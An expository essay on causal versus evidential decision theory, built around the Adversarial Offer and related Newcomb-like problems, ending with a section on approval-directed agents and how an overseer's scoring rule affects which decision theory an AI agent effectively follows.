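The rock-paper-scissors bot that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite won 61% more rounds than it lost, so it won about 62% of the rounds that weren't ties. A seller who predicted a buyer's choice between two boxes with that accuracy would lose money by offering a $3 prize, because the boxes she sold would hold more on average than the $1 she charged. With a prize of $2.20, she would earn about 16 cents per sale. But such bots predict a player's next move from his earlier moves and from data on other players, whereas the seller may meet a buyer only once.

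A causalist might say that anyone the seller can predict isn't really following CDT, because following it includes outguessing her or choosing randomly enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that, on this view, no deterministic program could follow CDT if the seller had its source code. They find this conclusion unsatisfactory, and the program seems to lack nothing that CDT requires, since it can calculate the causal expected utility of every option and choose the highest. They add that the seller could in principle use an atom-by-atom copy to predict any other physical agent that chooses deterministically.

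Neal describes how a predictor could predict people accurately enough to be useful without copying them. The predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as whether they have taken a philosophy course, and finds out how often people in each category take one box in Newcomb's problem. To do this, it has to trick an initial group into believing that it can already predict them, and record what they do. Asking hypothetical questions isn't enough, because people may act differently when the money is real.

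In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that always predicts the majority choice in each person's category will correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, it can predict one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Its accuracy is then 77%, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing.

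Neal made up these proportions, but he also discusses a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their earlier answers in the session. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, using only those answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the people who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Neal thinks the rule would be less accurate for other people, because they chose it to fit these 40.

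This kind of prediction is harder in the Adversarial Offer. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who learns how people like him usually choose will still take both boxes. But a buyer who learns that people like him usually take B1 will expect B1 to be empty and take B2 instead. So the seller has to use facts about the buyer that he doesn't know, or doesn't know are relevant. Neal leaves open whether a buyer's wavering between the boxes would make the offer impossible to set up. These difficulties may leave the seller with only a small edge over people, though that is enough. These difficulties don't protect a deterministic program from a seller who can read its code, because she can work out which box it will settle on.

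### Giving the buyer a coin

Suppose the buyer now has a fair coin whose landing the seller can't predict, and she always predicts that a buyer will take one box or the other, never that he will decline. If he lets the coin choose the box, she is right only half the time and he gains 50 cents on average. EDT therefore favors tossing the coin, since declining is worth nothing and picking a box himself loses 25 cents on average.

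CDT never gives the buyer a reason to choose by tossing a coin. If v1 and v2 are the causal expected utilities of buying B1 and B2, a toss is worth ½v1 + ½v2, which can't exceed the larger of v1 and v2. When one box looks better, he should buy it. When they tie, a toss is as good as buying either. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent can therefore follow CDT, settle every tie by alphabetical order and never randomize.

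Other followers of CDT might toss a coin whenever there is a tie. The seller could respond by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, since the decision to use a coin may be as predictable as any other. Nozick attached a similar condition to Newcomb's problem. In the Adversarial Offer, however, it undermines the proof that CDT buys, which relies on at least one box being full. If the buyer's credence that she predicted a toss is r, his credences that B1 and B2 are full may add up to only 1 − r. With a $3 prize, he is then guaranteed to want a box only if r is below ⅓. A buyer who thinks the seller probably predicted a toss may decline and lose nothing.

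The seller can tempt him again with a larger prize. Any prize above 2/(1 − r) dollars will make some box look worth buying, but the larger the prize, the more accurately she must predict. If r is 50%, the prize must exceed $4, so she profits only if more than 75% of the boxes she sells are empty. If r is 90%, the prize must exceed $20, so more than 95% must be empty.

A simpler approach is for the seller to watch the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine her emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin or detects the brain activity of someone reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Tossing a coin then causes the boxes to be empty, and CDT takes that effect into account. If she always notices, he loses $1 by tossing a coin and buying a box.

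The seller doesn't have to catch him every time he tosses a coin. Let f be the average of his credences that B1 and B2 are full, and let d be the probability that she catches him. The toss is then worth 3f(1 − d) − 1 dollars, which is less than the better box is worth whenever d is above zero. Under CDT, the coin had no advantage even without detection, so a slight risk of detection is enough to make him prefer not to use it. He then picks a box in some other way, and if the seller can predict his choice, he loses money as before.

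The buyer could try to randomise in his head. In Neal's example, a person adds up the digits of his phone number and lets his choice depend on whether the sum is even. He doesn't know the result until he does the sum, but a seller who knows his number and guesses his method can predict it.

### Ratifiable choices

A stricter rule than ordinary CDT does give the buyer a reason to toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the rule to Richard Jeffrey, who wanted EDT to recommend two-boxing and proposed that people should make only ratifiable decisions, which still look best once made. Paul Weirich and William Harper adapted the idea to CDT. In their version, an option a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b,

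Σ Pr(K | a) · V(a, K) ≥ Σ Pr(K | a) · V(b, K)

Both sides use credences conditional on a. The agent assumes that he will do a, then compares the causal values of all his options on that assumption. EDT instead evaluates each option using credences conditional on that option.

Each row of the next table assumes that the buyer has settled on one of the four options in the Adversarial Offer, and gives the causal value of each option. The seller is 75% accurate, except about how the coin will land.

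| Option he has settled on | Buy B1 | Buy B2 | Toss and buy | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | $1.63 | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Toss and buy | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

As in the offer without a coin, buying B1, buying B2 and buying nothing all fail the test. Tossing the coin is the buyer's only ratifiable option, because once he has settled on it, no alternative looks better. A buyer who insists on ratifiable choices will therefore toss the coin and make 50 cents on average.

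However, this depends on how the seller responds when she predicts a toss. If she leaves both boxes empty, a buyer who has settled on tossing will think they are probably empty and prefer to decline. Once he settles on declining, he expects both boxes to be full and wants to buy. In that case no option is ratifiable, so he can't use the rule to choose.

A defender of the rule could insist that a rational agent can also hide that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the defender might as well insist that such predictors are impossible or irrelevant. That slightly overstates the point, because someone might be able to conceal a coin toss but not his other habits. Still, the buyer now needs his decision to toss a coin to be unpredictable, as well as the result. A program can get random numbers from a physical device, but anyone who reads its code can see when it will use them.

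### Deliberating until the credences settle

Some causalists think that careful deliberation can lead to a similar balance without a coin. In Brian Skyrms's model, an agent starts with some credence that it will choose each act and calculates the acts' causal values. It then becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act looks better, which changes its credences about the prediction and therefore the causal values. It repeats this until nothing changes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes James Joyce's argument for this approach, which is that people should choose only once they have used all the information available to them. That information includes an agent's own leanings, because they are evidence about what the predictor expected.

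In the Adversarial Offer, let b be the buyer's credence that he will take B1, and assume that he is sure he will buy one of the boxes. His credence that B1 is full is then 0.75 − 0.5b, and his credence that B2 is full is 0.25 + 0.5b. Suppose he starts out 90% confident that he will take B1, and that each round of deliberation halves the distance between b and 50%:

| Credence that he will take B1 | Expected contents of B1 | Expected contents of B2 |
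|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.90 | $2.10 |
| 70% | $1.20 | $1.80 |
| 60% | $1.35 | $1.65 |
| 50% (the limit) | $1.50 | $1.50 |

At even credences, he expects each box to hold $1.50 on average, and each costs only $1. He therefore expects to gain 50 cents by buying either box and nothing by declining, so he still buys.

After deliberating, he still has no preference between the boxes, so something else has to break the tie. If the tiebreaker is truly random, he gains 50 cents on average. If it is a habit, such as reaching for the box on the left, and the seller predicts the result correctly 75% of the time, he loses 25 cents on average. This can happen even though his own credences are even, because they reflect only what he knows about himself and the seller may know more about him.

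The agent's deliberation can itself make him predictable. In the example, b approaches 50% from above, so B2 looks better after every round. If he runs out of time before reaching an exact tie, he will take B2. A seller who knows how he deliberates, and that he started out leaning towards B1, can predict this choice.

The buyer also learns more when habit breaks the tie than when a coin does. If the coin picks B1, he has no new evidence about the prediction, and the box is still worth $1.50 to him. If habit leads him to B1, he has evidence that the seller expected B1, and the box's value to him falls to 75 cents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce both accept that deliberation may end in a set of probabilities and that the agent may regret the act that follows, but only Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality. Arif Ahmed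 and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

Joyce's position is consistent, but it means that a buyer can deliberate perfectly and still buy a box when the seller expects to profit from the sale. To avoid the loss, the buyer would have to know as much as the seller does about how he breaks ties. If he did, he would use that knowledge in his deliberation, and whichever box he expected to take would look worse again.

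### Self-knowledge and the tickle defence

Self-knowledge can also change what EDT recommends. The tickle defence of smoking relies on the agent noticing the desire that the lesion causes. For Newcomb's problem, the philosopher Ellery Eells replaced that desire with what he called a "metatickle", the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that whatever causes both the choice and the prediction affects a rational agent's choice only through these. If T is a full description of them and M is the proposition that the million is in the box, then

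Pr(M | one box, T) = Pr(M | both boxes, T) = Pr(M | T)

Given T, her choice is no longer evidence about the million, so EDT uses the same weights for both acts, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

Neal disputes Eells's assumption about the cause. He imagines a lesion that affects which decision rule people follow, while everyone has the same beliefs and desire to smoke. Before choosing, an agent then couldn't tell from her feelings whether she had the lesion. Eells thought the lesion couldn't affect rational people in this way because they would all follow the same rule. Neal answers that many people hold mistaken views about decision theory for decades despite careful thought.

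Skyrms raised a different problem, which applies even if Eells is right about the cause. He asked what would happen during deliberation if the correlation between the act and the million weakened as the agent became surer of what she would do. While she is undecided, the correlation is strong and EDT favours one box, so she becomes more confident that she will take one box, which weakens the correlation. Once the million is only 0.1 percentage points more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, the two acts have equal value and her deliberation stops. She is then, in Skyrms's words, "almost sure that one box is the way to go". An agent settles on both boxes only if she is nearly certain from the start that she will take both.

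Huttegger thinks she has stopped too early. At the tie, her choice is still evidence about the million, so she has more to learn about herself. In his model, Pr(M | one box) and Pr(M | both boxes) keep moving towards each other past the tie until they are equal, and then stay equal.

Suppose the difference between these two credences starts at 0.8 and halves each round. After nine rounds it is about 0.0016, and one-boxing is still ahead by about $560. After ten rounds it is about 0.0008, and two-boxing is ahead by about $220. From then on, she becomes more confident that she will take both boxes. Huttegger argues that this happens from almost any starting point and for a wide range of models in which the correlation fades completely.

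David Lewis had already replied to Eells that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know their own beliefs and desires well. Huttegger responds that a comparison of the two theories should use the best version of each, applied to agents who can follow it. But he accepts that his reconciliation fails if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. Her choice then remains evidence about whether the million is there, however long she deliberates, and if the remaining correlation is strong enough, EDT still recommends taking one box.

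The tickle defence would be less welcome to evidentialists in the Adversarial Offer. If self-knowledge removed the correlation, an evidential buyer would weight the boxes by unconditional credences, as a causal buyer does, and buy one. If his self-knowledge covered everything the seller used for her prediction, the box he chose would be full at least half the time and he would make a profit, as would a causal buyer who knew himself equally well. If the seller knows something about the buyer that he doesn't know himself, the correlation remains. An evidential buyer who realises this declines when the correlation is strong enough to make the purchase a losing bet, whereas a causal buyer who realises it still buys a box.

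## Changes to causal decision theory that would refuse the offer

A causalist who thinks the buyer should decline the Adversarial Offer can try to change CDT while keeping its advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One proposal deals with the Opt-Out scenario, where the buyer pays 20 cents on Monday because he knows he will buy a box on Tuesday.

### Choosing policies instead of acts

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe *policy-CDT*, in which an agent evaluates whole policies and then follows the one it would have committed to at the start. In the Opt-Out scenario, the buyer has four policies. He can pay the 20 cents, or refuse and then buy B1, B2 or nothing. Refusing both offers costs nothing, so it is always better than paying, and a buyer who follows policy-CDT does not pay.

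He still buys a box. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so policy-CDT weights the possible contents of the boxes by unconditional credences on Monday too. He saves the fee but loses more than that on average by buying. He makes only one choice in the original Adversarial Offer, so policy-CDT recommends the same action there as ordinary CDT.

The agent also can't settle on which box to buy. Schwarz points out that some plans have the highest causal expected utility only if the agent believes he won't choose them, and both buying policies here are such plans.

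Policy-CDT also has to specify when the agent's commitments begin. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. On Thursday the agent would want to commit to one-boxing, because the scan would detect the commitment. If commitments date from the first decision, policy-CDT therefore recommends taking one box on Saturday. If the agent had no decision to make on Thursday, its first decision would come after the scan, and policy-CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Few causalists would accept that the right choice on Saturday depends on whether the agent had an earlier decision to make about a peppermint.

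Choosing an earlier starting point doesn't remove the problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* notes that a predictor might rely on the agent's genes. A causalist would then recommend two-boxing from any starting point after the agent's birth, but might recommend one-boxing from an earlier one. Oesterheld and Conitzer are also unsure what policy-CDT should recommend if the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision, since it is unclear whether one policy should cover both people.

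The philosopher Gerard Rothfus has proposed a plan-based CDT, which Solomon mentions as a possible answer to Two Rooms. In that problem, a follower of CDT takes $35 to avoid facing the Frustrater. Rothfus's version values present and future acts in the same way, so the agent enters Room 2, as the Guaranteed Principle requires.

Rothfus also proves that valuing present and future acts alike doesn't always satisfy the principle. It can fail, for example, in a variation on Newcomb Insurance where Room 1 pays $20 and Room 2 offers a choice between $25 and a gamble. The gamble wins $75 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the agent to enter Room 2, and loses $125 otherwise.

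- At the door, the agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely, so the gamble is worth ½ × $75 − ½ × $125 = −$25.
- Once he has entered, he is 90% confident that the predictor expected it, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125 = $55, and he prefers it to the $25.

If he foresees that he will gamble, he values Room 2 at −$25 and takes the $20 in Room 1, although he could have guaranteed himself $25. The conflict arises because entering gives him new evidence. In a later abstract on the directory PhilPeople, Rothfus argues that every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces similar trouble, given the assumptions behind such objections.

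### Imprecise credences and a worst-case rule

Another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's suggestions would make the buyer refuse the original offer. The proof that a buyer who follows CDT accepts it assumes that he has one exact credence in each prediction. He might instead consider a set of credence functions, each a complete assignment of credences, and judge every option by its lowest causal expected utility across the set.

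Suppose the buyer leaves open what he will do, so that his set includes functions on which he is certain to buy B1, certain to buy B2 and certain to decline. The seller is still 75% accurate and makes her two possible errors equally often. For each box, his credence that it is full then ranges from 25% to 87.5%.

| Option | Lowest causal value | Highest causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 |
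| Buy B2 | −$0.25 | $1.63 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 |

Under the worst-case rule, he buys nothing. If he foresees this on Monday, he also has no reason to pay the 20 cents. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, the lowest causal value is $100,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so someone following the rule would still take both.

A larger prize won't persuade this buyer to buy unless it also makes the sale unprofitable for the seller. If the prize is x dollars and the seller's accuracy is a, the lowest value of a box is (1 − a)x − 1, which is negative exactly when the seller expects a profit. But the buyer refuses only if his set of credences is wide enough. If he only considers credences between 40% and 60% that a given box is full, its lowest value is 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, and he buys.

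The rule conflicts with a principle, accepted by some philosophers, that a rational agent must take at least one of two complementary bets. B1 and B2 are roughly complementary, because whenever one is empty the other is full. Anyone with a single credence function satisfies the principle, and the seller profits from this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley's argument that agents with imprecise credences should not satisfy it.

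### Whether the evidence supports exact credences

*Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* (Borchert, 2023) gives a reason to adopt imprecise credences that is independent of the seller's offer, so a causalist who adopts them need not be making an exception for one awkward case. Suppose an agent knows that a box of coloured balls contains exactly three blue ones, and that one of those has a red spot. If someone draws a ball, the agent's credence that it has a red spot given that it is blue should be ⅓. But the evidence doesn't fix the unconditional credence that it has a red spot, because the agent doesn't know how many other balls there are or how many have spots.

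Borchert thinks predictors create the same situation. A record of 10,000 earlier predictions can justify exact credences about what the predictor foresaw given each act, without justifying an exact unconditional credence about what it foresaw this time. An agent can then calculate evidential expected utilities but not causal ones, and so can't use CDT to choose in the Frustrater. Borchert thinks the same reasoning applies to Oesterheld and Conitzer's case.

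A critic can answer that the missing numbers don't matter, because for every possible set of numbers, some box looks better than declining. Borchert replies that no single box looks better for all of them. Suppose an envelope holds $90, and one of two boxes holds $100 while the other is empty. One of the boxes is certainly better than the envelope, but the envelope is the sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which box that is.

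The comparison is weaker than it looks. The $90 is attractive because, to an agent with no idea where the money is, each box is worth only $50 on average. In the Frustrater, averaging the credence functions produces another credence function, on which some box is still worth more than the envelope. So Borchert's reply works only if the agent refuses to average, as an agent using the worst-case rule does.

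The critic can also say that the buyer should work out the missing credences from what he expects to do. For example, if he is sure he will buy B1, he should be 75% confident that the seller predicted it. Borchert objects that an act's merits shouldn't depend on how likely the agent thinks he is to perform it. Suppose a friendly predictor puts $100 in a black box if it expects the agent to take that box, and $10 in a silver box if it expects him to take the silver one. An agent with a weakness for shiny things expects to take the silver box. He is therefore confident that it holds $10 and that the black box is empty, so under CDT he should take the silver box.

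Borchert thinks the agent should set aside his prediction of what he will choose and see that the black box is the better choice. Joyce thinks the agent's belief about where the money is justifies his choice, even if that belief rests partly on such a prediction. Borchert admits that it seems odd to call choosing the silver box irrational for someone overwhelmingly confident that the black one is empty.

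Borchert challenges critics to find a case in which exact unconditional credences are justified and stable, but declining is still the only rational choice. The seller's sales records may provide one. Suppose the buyer knows that the seller predicted B1 for half her past customers and B2 for the rest, and that 75% of the boxes she sold were empty. Before he starts to favor either box, these records support a credence of ½ in each prediction. Under CDT, each box then has an expected profit of 50 cents, although past customers lost 25 cents on average. Borchert could object that the buyer's credences will shift once he starts to favor a box, but this objection would rely on the self-predictions that Borchert wants him to set aside.

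### What the worst-case rule costs

If CDT doesn't recommend an option, the buyer needs another rule, and some rules for imprecise credences don't require him to decline. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-Admissibility, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one credence function in the buyer's set. Declining doesn't have the highest expected utility on any of them, so the rule forbids it.

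Borchert also considers a rule that minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between an option's causal value and that of the best available option. In the Frustrater, the largest regret is $60 for the envelope and $100 for either box, so the rule recommends the envelope. In the Adversarial Offer, with the buyer's set of credences, the largest regret is $1.63 for declining and $1.88 for buying either box, so this rule also recommends declining.

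Borchert acknowledges that the worst-case rule can lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose a stranger has pulled toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, and the agent's credence that the next object will be toothpaste ranges from 10% to 90%. The agent can also bet on a fair coin that has already landed, winning $2 on heads or losing $1 on tails. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so the agent wants to take it.

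Now a friend who has seen both the coin and the next object offers to tell the agent whether "heads" and "toothpaste" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, heads is as likely as toothpaste. The agent's credence in heads then ranges from 10% to 90%, so the bet's lowest expected value is 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70, and he turns it down. If they don't match, heads is as likely as something other than toothpaste, which gives the same range. The agent can foresee that either answer will lead him to turn down a good bet, so he would rather not hear it.

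### Risk aversion

Solomon's defence of CDT lets the agent keep exact credences but makes him averse to risk. A box in the Adversarial Offer is then worth

−$1 + $3 × r(c)

where c is the buyer's credence that the box is full and r is a function that expresses his attitude to risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, for whom r(c) = c, so the defence doesn't cover their case as they state it. Solomon stays neutral on whether risk aversion of this kind is rational. If it is merely permissible, a risk-neutral follower of CDT can still lose money to the seller without making any mistake about risk.

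Even the usual $3 prize can tempt a cautious buyer. Suppose he squares his credences when he values a box, so that r(c) = c². When he thinks he is equally likely to buy either box and certain to buy one, he gives each a 56.25% chance of being full and values it at −$0.05, so declining looks better. But once he is sure he will decline, he gives each box an 87.5% chance of being full and values it at $1.30.

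Solomon also combines risk aversion with the kind of deliberation that Skyrms modelled. In the Frustrater with a 90% reliable predictor, a cautious agent ends up about 85% confident that he will take the envelope. The same calculation gives a much less cautious result in the Adversarial Offer. The buyer's credences settle when he thinks each box has a 57.7% chance of being full, because all three options are then worth $0 (3 × 0.577² is about 1). That requires him to be 47.6% confident that he will buy B1, 47.6% that he will buy B2, and 4.8% that he will decline. If he acts in line with these credences, he buys about 95% of the time.

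Risk aversion does help with some other objections to CDT. In Egan's Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he thinks that probably only a psychopath would press it. Pressing has a value of 100 to him if he survives and −1,000 if he dies. If he is currently 95% confident that he is not a psychopath, ordinary CDT values pressing at 45 and recommends it. If risk aversion is modeled by squaring that credence, the value falls to −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so he does not press.

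It doesn't help in Ahmed's case, which Solomon calls Dicing with Death. The man in Damascus can now toss a coin to choose his city, and Death can't foresee how it will land. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously use the coin. But all three options have the same worst outcome, and if the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, they also give him the same chance of survival. Caution therefore gives him no reason to prefer the coin. Solomon welcomes this limit as a sign that the theory doesn't explain too much, but the limit leaves causalists without an answer to Ahmed.

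### A hybrid of Newcomb's problem and the Frustrater

Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer designed a test for theories that try to support both choices. In their test, an agent can take box A, take box B, take an envelope, or pay $20 for the same envelope. One predictor fills the boxes to frustrate anyone who takes a box, as in the Frustrater but with $200 instead of $100. Another predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expects the agent to pay.

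| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted taking the envelope | Predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay $20 for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Paying is like one-boxing, because it is evidence of extra money but always leaves the agent $20 worse off than taking the same envelope for free. The predictor still frustrates anyone who chooses a box, just as before. Borchert and Spencer therefore argue that someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should take the envelope here without paying.

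A compromise between EDT and CDT can't produce this result. Suppose a theory gives weight w to an option's evidential value and 1 − w to its causal value. With perfect predictors, the evidential values are $0 for either box, $40 for the envelope and $60 for paying. The causal value of paying is $20 less than that of taking the envelope, and the causal value of at least one box is at least $60 more than that of the envelope. If w is above ½, paying beats taking the envelope. If w is ½ or less, that box beats the envelope by at least 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $40 = $10.

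Two theories designed with both choices in mind also fail. One is Gallow's, which compares options in pairs, according to how each would compare with the other if the agent had settled on it. In the original Frustrater, an agent who settles on a box expects $40 less than the envelope would give him, while one who settles on the envelope gives up only $10, so the theory recommends the envelope. If there is $200 to divide between the boxes, settling on the envelope means giving up $60, so the theory recommends the boxes. Borchert and Spencer find this odd, because adding money to the boxes doesn't make them any less frustrating.

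Spencer's own theory starts from the most detailed description of the world and removes detail until some option is best both now and supposing the agent will choose it. In the hybrid, an option meets this condition only when the description leaves out what the envelope holds, and the theory then recommends paying $20. If the predictor that fills the boxes also adds the extra $40 to them, the theory recommends taking the envelope for free, even though every payoff is the same.

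Risk aversion fails the test even before the two problems are combined. When the boxes hold $200 between them, an agent who squares his credences always values at least one box at $50 or more, so he never takes a $40 envelope. The worst-case rule passes because, if the agent leaves all four predictions open, the lowest causal value is $0 for either box, $20 for paying and $40 for taking the envelope. He therefore takes the envelope without paying. Minimising the largest regret leads him to the same choice.

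### Agents that may be simulations

An agent that reasons causally can also choose to one-box if it thinks it might be the predictor's simulation, because its choice could then determine what is in the opaque box. If it assigns a probability of ½ to being the simulation, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. One-boxing is worth more at any probability above about 0.1%.

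A predictor could achieve 75% accuracy by tossing a coin, simulating the agent if it lands tails, and deciding at random whether to fill the box if it lands heads. The agent's credence that it is the simulation should then be ¼ according to halfers in the Sleeping Beauty dispute, and ⅓ according to thirders. CDT favours one-boxing at either credence.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* asks when this approach works in general. It considers an agent that chooses a policy and other parties, such as predictors or twins, whose behaviour depends on that policy. A function F gives the probabilities of their acts for each policy the agent might have. The aim is to find beliefs about where the agent is that make the best policy ratifiable. "Best" here means best on average, counting the correlation between the agent and the others, as EDT would. The paper proves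 that the following methods work under these conditions:

| Method | Condition on F |
|---|---|
| Model the other parties as running a fixed number of simulations | F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients |
| Approximate their behaviour with more and more simulations | F is continuous, so a small change of policy never makes their behaviour jump |
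| Use simulations that match only the effects of small changes of policy | F is differentiable, so it has a definite rate of change at every policy |
| Weight the credence in being each party by how strongly it responds to the agent, without assuming simulations | F is differentiable |

In the approximation method, the best policy need not be ratifiable at any one step, but some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches the best ones. All the methods assume that the parties randomise independently each time they act.

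These results show that the agent may settle on the best policy, not that it must. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of her first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she simulated Dorothea three times and copied the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore gives a credence of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. Three policies are ratifiable:

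| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| 36% | 1.68 |
| 88% | 2.19 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is her best policy, and cooperating 36% of the time is her worst.

Even with these beliefs, a buyer can't settle on declining the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller predicts with one perfect simulation, and the buyer thinks he is equally likely to be the simulation or the real buyer. If he plans to decline and is the real buyer, both boxes are full, so buying one would gain him $2. If he is the simulation, buying would empty one of the boxes, but the real buyer would still decline and lose nothing. His expected gain from buying is therefore $1, so he wants to change his mind.

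He does better if he can randomise and the simulation randomises independently of him. His best policy is then to buy B1, buy B2 or decline with probability ⅓ each. He buys two times in three, and the box he buys is full two times in three, so he gains about 67 cents per offer on average. This policy is ratifiable. But the original offer rules out randomness that the seller can't predict. A seller who allows it can still leave both boxes empty whenever she foresees that he will randomise. Her behaviour then changes abruptly as soon as his policy includes any randomness, so F is not continuous and the theorems don't apply.

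The paper also proves that in some discontinuous cases, no theory of self-locating beliefs can make the best policy ratifiable. The proof assumes only that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, treats its act as affecting what that copy does, and gives no credence to situations that can't arise.

Some causalists defend one-boxing without appealing to simulations. Spohn does so in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, using models that represent how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer count his theory among those under which an agent would refuse both boxes in the Adversarial Offer.

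## How an overseer's scoring rule shapes the agent's choice

The repairs so far change how the buyer reasons. If the buyer is a program, its designer can instead build it to seek high scores from an overseer who rates its acts. Two decision theories then affect what it does: the one the program uses to forecast its score and the one the overseer uses to value an act. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, works out which of the two determines the program's choice.

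### Agents that seek approval

The idea of an *approval-directed* agent comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who describes it in *Approval directed agents*, an article on the website Arbital. In the article, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly its *overseer*, a person named Hugh, would rate each possible act if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the act with the highest expected rating.

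Christiano thinks approval-directed agents spare designers from settling hard questions in advance. An AI that pursues a fixed goal may never correct a bad choice of decision theory, whereas an approval-directed agent does whatever its overseer approves of when the question comes up. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* makes the same point about decision theory. Oesterheld's result shows that this advantage depends on what the overseer can see.

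Oesterheld uses approval-directed agents to model reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose acts that earn high rewards. The overseer corresponds to the reward function. Oesterheld assumes that the overseer estimates how well things went according to a utility function U, which represents what the designer wants. An overseer could instead follow rules, such as giving the highest score for never buying a box.

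Christiano's bridge example shows why scores should reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates an act 1 if it is actually best and 0 otherwise, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for staying off, so it drives. But suppose a safe crossing is worth 1 and a collapse is worth −1,000. Driving across then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so Arthur should stay off.

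### The causal model and the two scoring formulas

Oesterheld's causal model has these parts:

- The *past* is the part of the world's history that influences the agent. In a Newcomb problem, it includes the disposition that the predictor studied, which is why the act is evidence about the prediction.
- The *act*, A, influences the future.
- The *observation*, O, is what the overseer sees of the past and the future.
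- The *private information*, X, tells the overseer something about how to calculate the score. It might concern human values that the agent's program can't represent. Nothing connects X to the act except that both affect the score.
- The *score*, R, depends directly on the act, the observation and the private information.

The overseer also knows everything the agent knows. With lower-case letters for particular values, she can score an act in two ways:

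Evidential scoring: R = E[U | a, o, x]

Causal scoring: R = E[U | do(a), o, x]

When an agent forecasts its score R, it can either condition on its act a or treat the act as an intervention, do(a). An evidential agent conditions on the act and maximises E[R | a]. A causal agent maximises E[R | do(a)], where the act gives no evidence about the past.

Two versions of Newcomb's problem show the extremes of what an overseer may see. In one, she eventually sees how much money the agent received. In the other, somebody secretly spends the money on things that raise U, and she sees only whether the agent took one box or two. She also sees only the act if it matters because it correlates with the choices of similar agents too far away to observe.

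### When the overseer sees the outcome

Suppose the observation tells the overseer so much that knowing the act would not change her estimate of U:

E[U | a, o, x] = E[U | o, x] = E[U | do(a), o, x]

Both scoring formulas then give the same score. For an evidential agent, the derivation is as follows:

1. The agent weights each possible score by its probability given the act, so E[R | a] = Σ P(o, x | a) · R(a, o, x), where the sum runs over everything the overseer might observe or privately know.
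2. Whichever formula the overseer uses, the score equals E[U | a, o, x]. The sum is therefore Σ P(o, x | a) · E[U | a, o, x].
3. By the *law of total expectation*, a present expectation equals the average of the expectations one might have after learning more, weighted by their probabilities. The sum is therefore E[U | a].

For a causal agent, do(a) replaces a throughout:

E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(o, x | do(a)) · E[U | do(a), o, x] = E[U | do(a)]

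The law still applies, because the probabilities under do(a) form an ordinary probability distribution. So the agent uses its own decision theory to rank acts by their value for U, and the overseer's theory makes no difference. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer of either kind who sees $1,000 gives a score of $1,000. An evidential agent takes one box because a high score is likely given that choice, and a causal agent takes both because this adds $1,000 to its score whatever the opaque box holds.

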